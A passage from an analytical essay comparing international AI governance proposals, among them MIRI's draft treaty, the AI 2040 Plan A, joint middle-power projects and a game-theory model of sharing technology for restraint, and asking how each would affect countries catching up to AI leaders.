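MIRI's draft therefore tries to slow algorithmic progress, out of concern about both steady gains and sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. They also worry that researchers could find an approach to AI that needs far less computation than today's methods, in which case a cap on training compute would offer little protection.

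The draft would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, approaches other than machine learning, and ways of spreading training across many small sites. It would also restrict the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international office would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. They could still develop AI for particular uses such as drug discovery or climate modelling. The technical body could also allow runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

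If the restrictions slowed efficiency gains from threefold to 1.2-fold a year, the effective compute allowed under a fixed cap would take more than 12 years to grow tenfold. The restrictions would also make computing costs fall more slowly, which would hurt followers waiting to afford a training run, though this would matter little for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

The restrictions might also reduce the leaders' advantage in new models. Developers could use only approved techniques in runs above 10^22 FLOP, so a leader would have to disclose a secret method to the technical body before using it at that scale. The draft does not specify who could read the list of approved techniques, but if members could, followers could learn which methods were worth using.

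Under the draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but sales to outsiders would be refused by default. Both the United States and China would have to approve any sale of chipmaking machines, even to a member. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave. Its chips would wear out within a few years, but its factories could keep making new ones for much longer.

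Anthropic supports export controls for a different purpose, to keep American laboratories ahead of Chinese ones. Under MIRI's draft, the controls would treat Chinese and American companies alike and cut off countries that refused to join. That gives followers a reason to join, but a state that joins mainly because it can't get chips any other way hasn't really chosen freely.

The hardest part would be deciding which research to ban. A better way to train a medical model may also work for a general-purpose one, and researchers could present general-purpose work as medical. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research. Governments might therefore be able to track many of them, though not the AI agents that now do part of the work. Scher and colleagues suggest paying some researchers to do other work, as an international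 centre founded in 1994 did for former Soviet nuclear scientists.

### Plan A and public research

The opposite approach is to let research continue but make it public. *AI 2040*, published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends, rather than predicts, a US-China agreement called Plan A that would delay superintelligence until about 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A*.

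The two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find nearly all existing ones and move them into licensed data centres that the other country's auditors could inspect. They would set a limit on how capable AI could be and raise it together. Existing companies would still train the models and sell access to them worldwide. In the mid-2030s the two countries would pause at about the level of the most gifted people and use those models to work on making stronger ones safe.

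According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, one of the plan's principles is that several companies in several countries should reach comparable capability, so that no single project gains an overwhelming lead. The team thinks it is dangerous in itself for one company or country to control the best AI, so it would count having more developers as partly a benefit. The 1 per cent calculation omits that benefit.

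Followers would catch up mainly by reading the leaders' research. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* would make public nearly all algorithms, code and experiment records from frontier projects. Anyone could also buy computing time inside the research data centres and run experiments on the newest models, with the same access as the companies' own staff. A late entrant could therefore learn how the best models work without building a data centre or recruiting from a leader.

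Finished models and some of the training data would stay inside the research centres. The centres would send out no more than about one megabyte a second, and everything they sent would go into a public record. At that speed, a thief using the whole connection would need 23 days to copy out a model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, or more than six years if the copying had to be hidden in 1 per cent of the traffic.

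The plan's authors made very rough guesses of how much algorithmic knowledge would leak to secret projects under three arrangements. Lawful followers should learn at least as much. If we read the guesses as shares of a leader's advantage on a logarithmic scale, they imply how much of a tenfold advantage in efficiency would remain:

| Arrangement | Share of algorithms leaked | What remains of a tenfold advantage |
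|---|---|---|
| Research is public | 67% | 2.1-fold |
| Researchers work behind a security boundary but can go home | 47% | 3.4-fold |
| Researchers stay on site and cannot communicate with outsiders | 14% | 7.2-fold |

Even under the strictest arrangement, some knowledge would spread, because people can memorise an algorithm. If research were public, the leader would keep an advantage mainly through data. That advantage could be larger than the table suggests, because Patel and Han found that better data had improved efficiency far more than better recipes.

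### How Plan A tries to limit the danger

Publishing algorithms also helps anyone training a model in secret. The authors accept this because they think bad regulation is more dangerous than secret projects, and that outside experts need to see the evidence to judge companies' safety claims. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* similarly argues that transparency could let people learn which practices are frightening and stop them.

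The main protection would be to have fewer new algorithms to leak. Regulators would hold back algorithmic progress, so that most improvement came from larger training runs in the monitored centres. These runs are much harder to copy than an idea, because a secret project would need the chips as well as the training method.

Alexander reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a country using the rest in secret would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That delay would depend heavily on how fast algorithms improved. If they improved threefold a year, then in under four years 1.5 per cent of a country's chips could do what its whole stock can do today. This would take ten years only if algorithms improved no faster than about 1.5-fold a year.

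Tying progress to larger runs would help poor followers less, because they could read the recipe for the newest model but might be unable to pay for a run of the required size. Wealthier companies that had fallen behind because of weak methods would gain the most.

The two plans would treat followers very differently:

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| New models | At most 10^24 FLOP, with exceptions | Up to a capability limit that rises over time |
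| Algorithmic research | Mostly restricted or banned | Slowed and made public |
| Large groups of chips | In declared sites under inspection | In licensed sites under inspection |
| How followers gain | Leaders' new models nearly stop improving | Followers learn the leaders' methods |
| Who decides | The United States and China, unless they admit others | The United States and China, with other states as near-voteless observers |

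### Objections to Plan A

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that researchers would discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, making control of data centres largely ineffective. The commenter wanted governments to limit advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances and to treat spreading it as a serious crime. One of the plan's authors replied that these restrictions would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, but was open to stricter rules if governments could reduce the harm.

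Another commenter pointed out that if the American and Chinese governments kept such an algorithm secret from everyone else, each could run it without the other finding out. The agreement would then depend on trust, which Plan A is designed to avoid.

The danger of open research depends partly on whether new methods work in small runs. A third commenter estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, close to the 88 per cent that Gundlach and colleagues estimated. If most future advances also depend on scale, published algorithms would be of little use to a secret project with few chips or to a small, law-abiding follower. If future advances work just as well at small scale, publication would help both.

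Plan A*, another suggestion in the thread, would tightly restrict the supply of chips but not algorithms. Its proponent thinks this could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years because researchers would have less compute for experiments. Followers could still learn from published work, but they would struggle to buy enough chips to close the gap in experiments and inference unless the restrictions gave them a larger share.

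The policy writer Séb Krier objects that a small elite would cap the world's computing power and create artificial scarcity that governments control. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that anyone could check the evidence behind a ban because the research would be public. Checking a decision still gives people less say than voting on it. The response also proposes cap-and-trade schemes, in which companies buy and sell permits under a fixed total. A follower that received permits at the start could use them or sell them to a leader. If the authorities auctioned all the permits, the leaders could probably outbid everyone else.

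Support for the deal might also weaken as the balance of power changed. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that inspections do not give either country a reason to keep accepting the deal as the other grows stronger. He adds that each would still have to trust the monitoring equipment and the other's declarations, and that much of the necessary technology does not exist yet. Successful catch-up could itself weaken the leader's support, because its advantage would shrink every year. The plan predicts that the leading companies and much of the American government would oppose public research for that reason.

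### Access to models and chips under supervision

Followers may not need to train dangerous models to benefit from AI. The simplest way to share the benefits is to sell or give them access to models that run in supervised data centres. Under Plan A, customers could send any request to these centres, but only the model's answers could leave. Companies would record risky uses, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics, while ordinary users could choose a somewhat older model and not have their conversations recorded.

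A customer in Kenya could then use nearly the same AI as one in California. But Abecassis and colleagues warn that a country relying on foreign models is vulnerable to the states that control them. The provider could copy the country's sensitive data, raise prices, weaken the service or cut off access. A country that downloads an open model can't be cut off suddenly, but the licence may forbid some uses, as Meta's forbids most military ones. Abecassis and colleagues also expect security agencies to press companies to stop releasing open models once they become dangerous enough.

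Selling answers doesn't completely separate the benefits from the means either, because customers can use the answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. They would have even more reason to do so if a supervised service became much more capable than anything they could train without it.

Placing chips in the follower's own country would give it more control. Under MIRI's draft, owners would keep their chips while inspectors monitored them. Inspectors could connect the chips with slow cables, because training with current methods needs much faster connections than inference does. A hospital system in Brazil could then run an existing model on chips located there, but those chips would be of little use for training a large model.

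The owner would still depend on foreign approval, because the United States and China could remotely switch off chips they could not verify. Scher and colleagues think secure versions of these controls could take two to five years to develop. They suggest lighter inspections for military and intelligence sites, but acknowledge that other members might find this unfair. States with many secret data centres would benefit most from this exception.

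### A joint project of middle powers

Several followers could train one model together. Abecassis and colleagues propose this for middle powers, which they call "bridge powers", and cite CERN and Airbus as examples of successful European cooperation. Training costs the same however many people later use the model, so members can split the cost. Inference costs grow with the number of users, so each country would pay for its own. Members could also share the cost of expert-written training data.

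The proposal does not assume a cap. It projects that the leading training run will cost $0.5 billion in 2025 and $6.6 billion in 2028, so the partners would have to spend more every year to keep up. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the maximum size of a run would stay fixed, and ten countries could split the $340 million cost of a run that size at $34 million each.

Followers might already have enough chips. Abecassis and colleagues count 79,000 H100 equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States in October 2025. That is probably too low, because the same count puts the total for the United States below what OpenAI alone used at the end of the year. Even so, about two-thirds of those chips could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days. For a 10^24 FLOP run, these countries would not need to share chips.

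A joint project also eases the conflict between catching up and spreading dangerous models. If ten countries trained one model together, they would add one developer at the ceiling instead of ten. But each member would probably want a copy on its own chips, and thieves could then steal the model from any of ten sites. If only one country kept the model, the other nine would depend on that country much as they now depend on American companies.

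### Trading technology for restraint

A leader could also share technology with a follower that agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) use game theory to work out when this would prevent a race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty run civilian nuclear programmes.

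Their preliminary paper models a leader and a laggard that build up knowledge over time, with no fixed end date. Research brings immediate benefits, but some discoveries harm both sides. Whoever first develops "transformative" AI wins a large prize, and the other suffers a loss. In each period, the players decide whether to do research and whether to share any of it. If the leader shares enough, the laggard can stop competing and still learn at the same expected rate, without having to repeat the leader's work or its mistakes.

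The size of the gap affects whether the leader and a laggard can avoid competing. When small advances in AI bring little benefit, the leader can persuade a laggard that is far enough behind not to compete. When small advances are more valuable and the final prize is large, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. Sometimes the gap must be neither too small nor too large, because a laggard that has almost caught up presumably prefers to try to win, while one that is very far behind cannot threaten the leader.

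Paying the laggard to stay out of the race often fails. Suppose winning is worth 100, racing costs 10, and the laggard has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Racing is then worth 20 to the laggard on average, so the leader would have to offer at least that much. If the laggard accepts yearly payments and stops its research, it falls further behind, and its chance of winning drops to 8 per cent. It would then lose 2 on average by racing, so the leader can safely stop paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

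Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise. Stafford and Trager find that such a deal can work even without perfect monitoring. They suggest the leader could share all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular advances on a schedule.

The model suggests that, under a cap, China could bargain for much more than Brazil could, because a Chinese laboratory seven months behind the frontier can credibly threaten to keep racing and Brazil can't. Any benefits Brazil received would be closer to a gift. Plan A offers other countries data centres, AI access and a share of the wealth, which Alexander calls "a nice gesture" that is not strictly necessary. A low cap would give a weaker state some leverage, because it would need only about 5,200 H100s to exceed a 10^24 limit tenfold in a 90-day training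 run. MIRI's draft calls for answering that threat with sanctions and, if necessary, disrupting the project.

The comparison with nuclear energy also has limits. Some scholars argue that even civilian nuclear assistance spread weapons technology, and the line between safe and dangerous uses is much less clear for AI. A method that makes a model better at designing medicines may also make it better at designing pathogens. The leader could share finished products instead, such as the medicines or access to a supervised model. But these products would do little to help the laggard resume racing, so by the logic of Stafford and Trager's model, the leader could stop supplying them once the laggard had fallen far enough behind.

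The safest things to share are therefore those a leader can most easily take back. Chips fall in the middle by this measure. A follower with chips on its own soil could leave the agreement and keep using them, unless someone else can switch them off. The threat of the follower leaving gives the leader a reason to keep its promises. That threat lasts until the chips wear out, or much longer if the follower can make its own.
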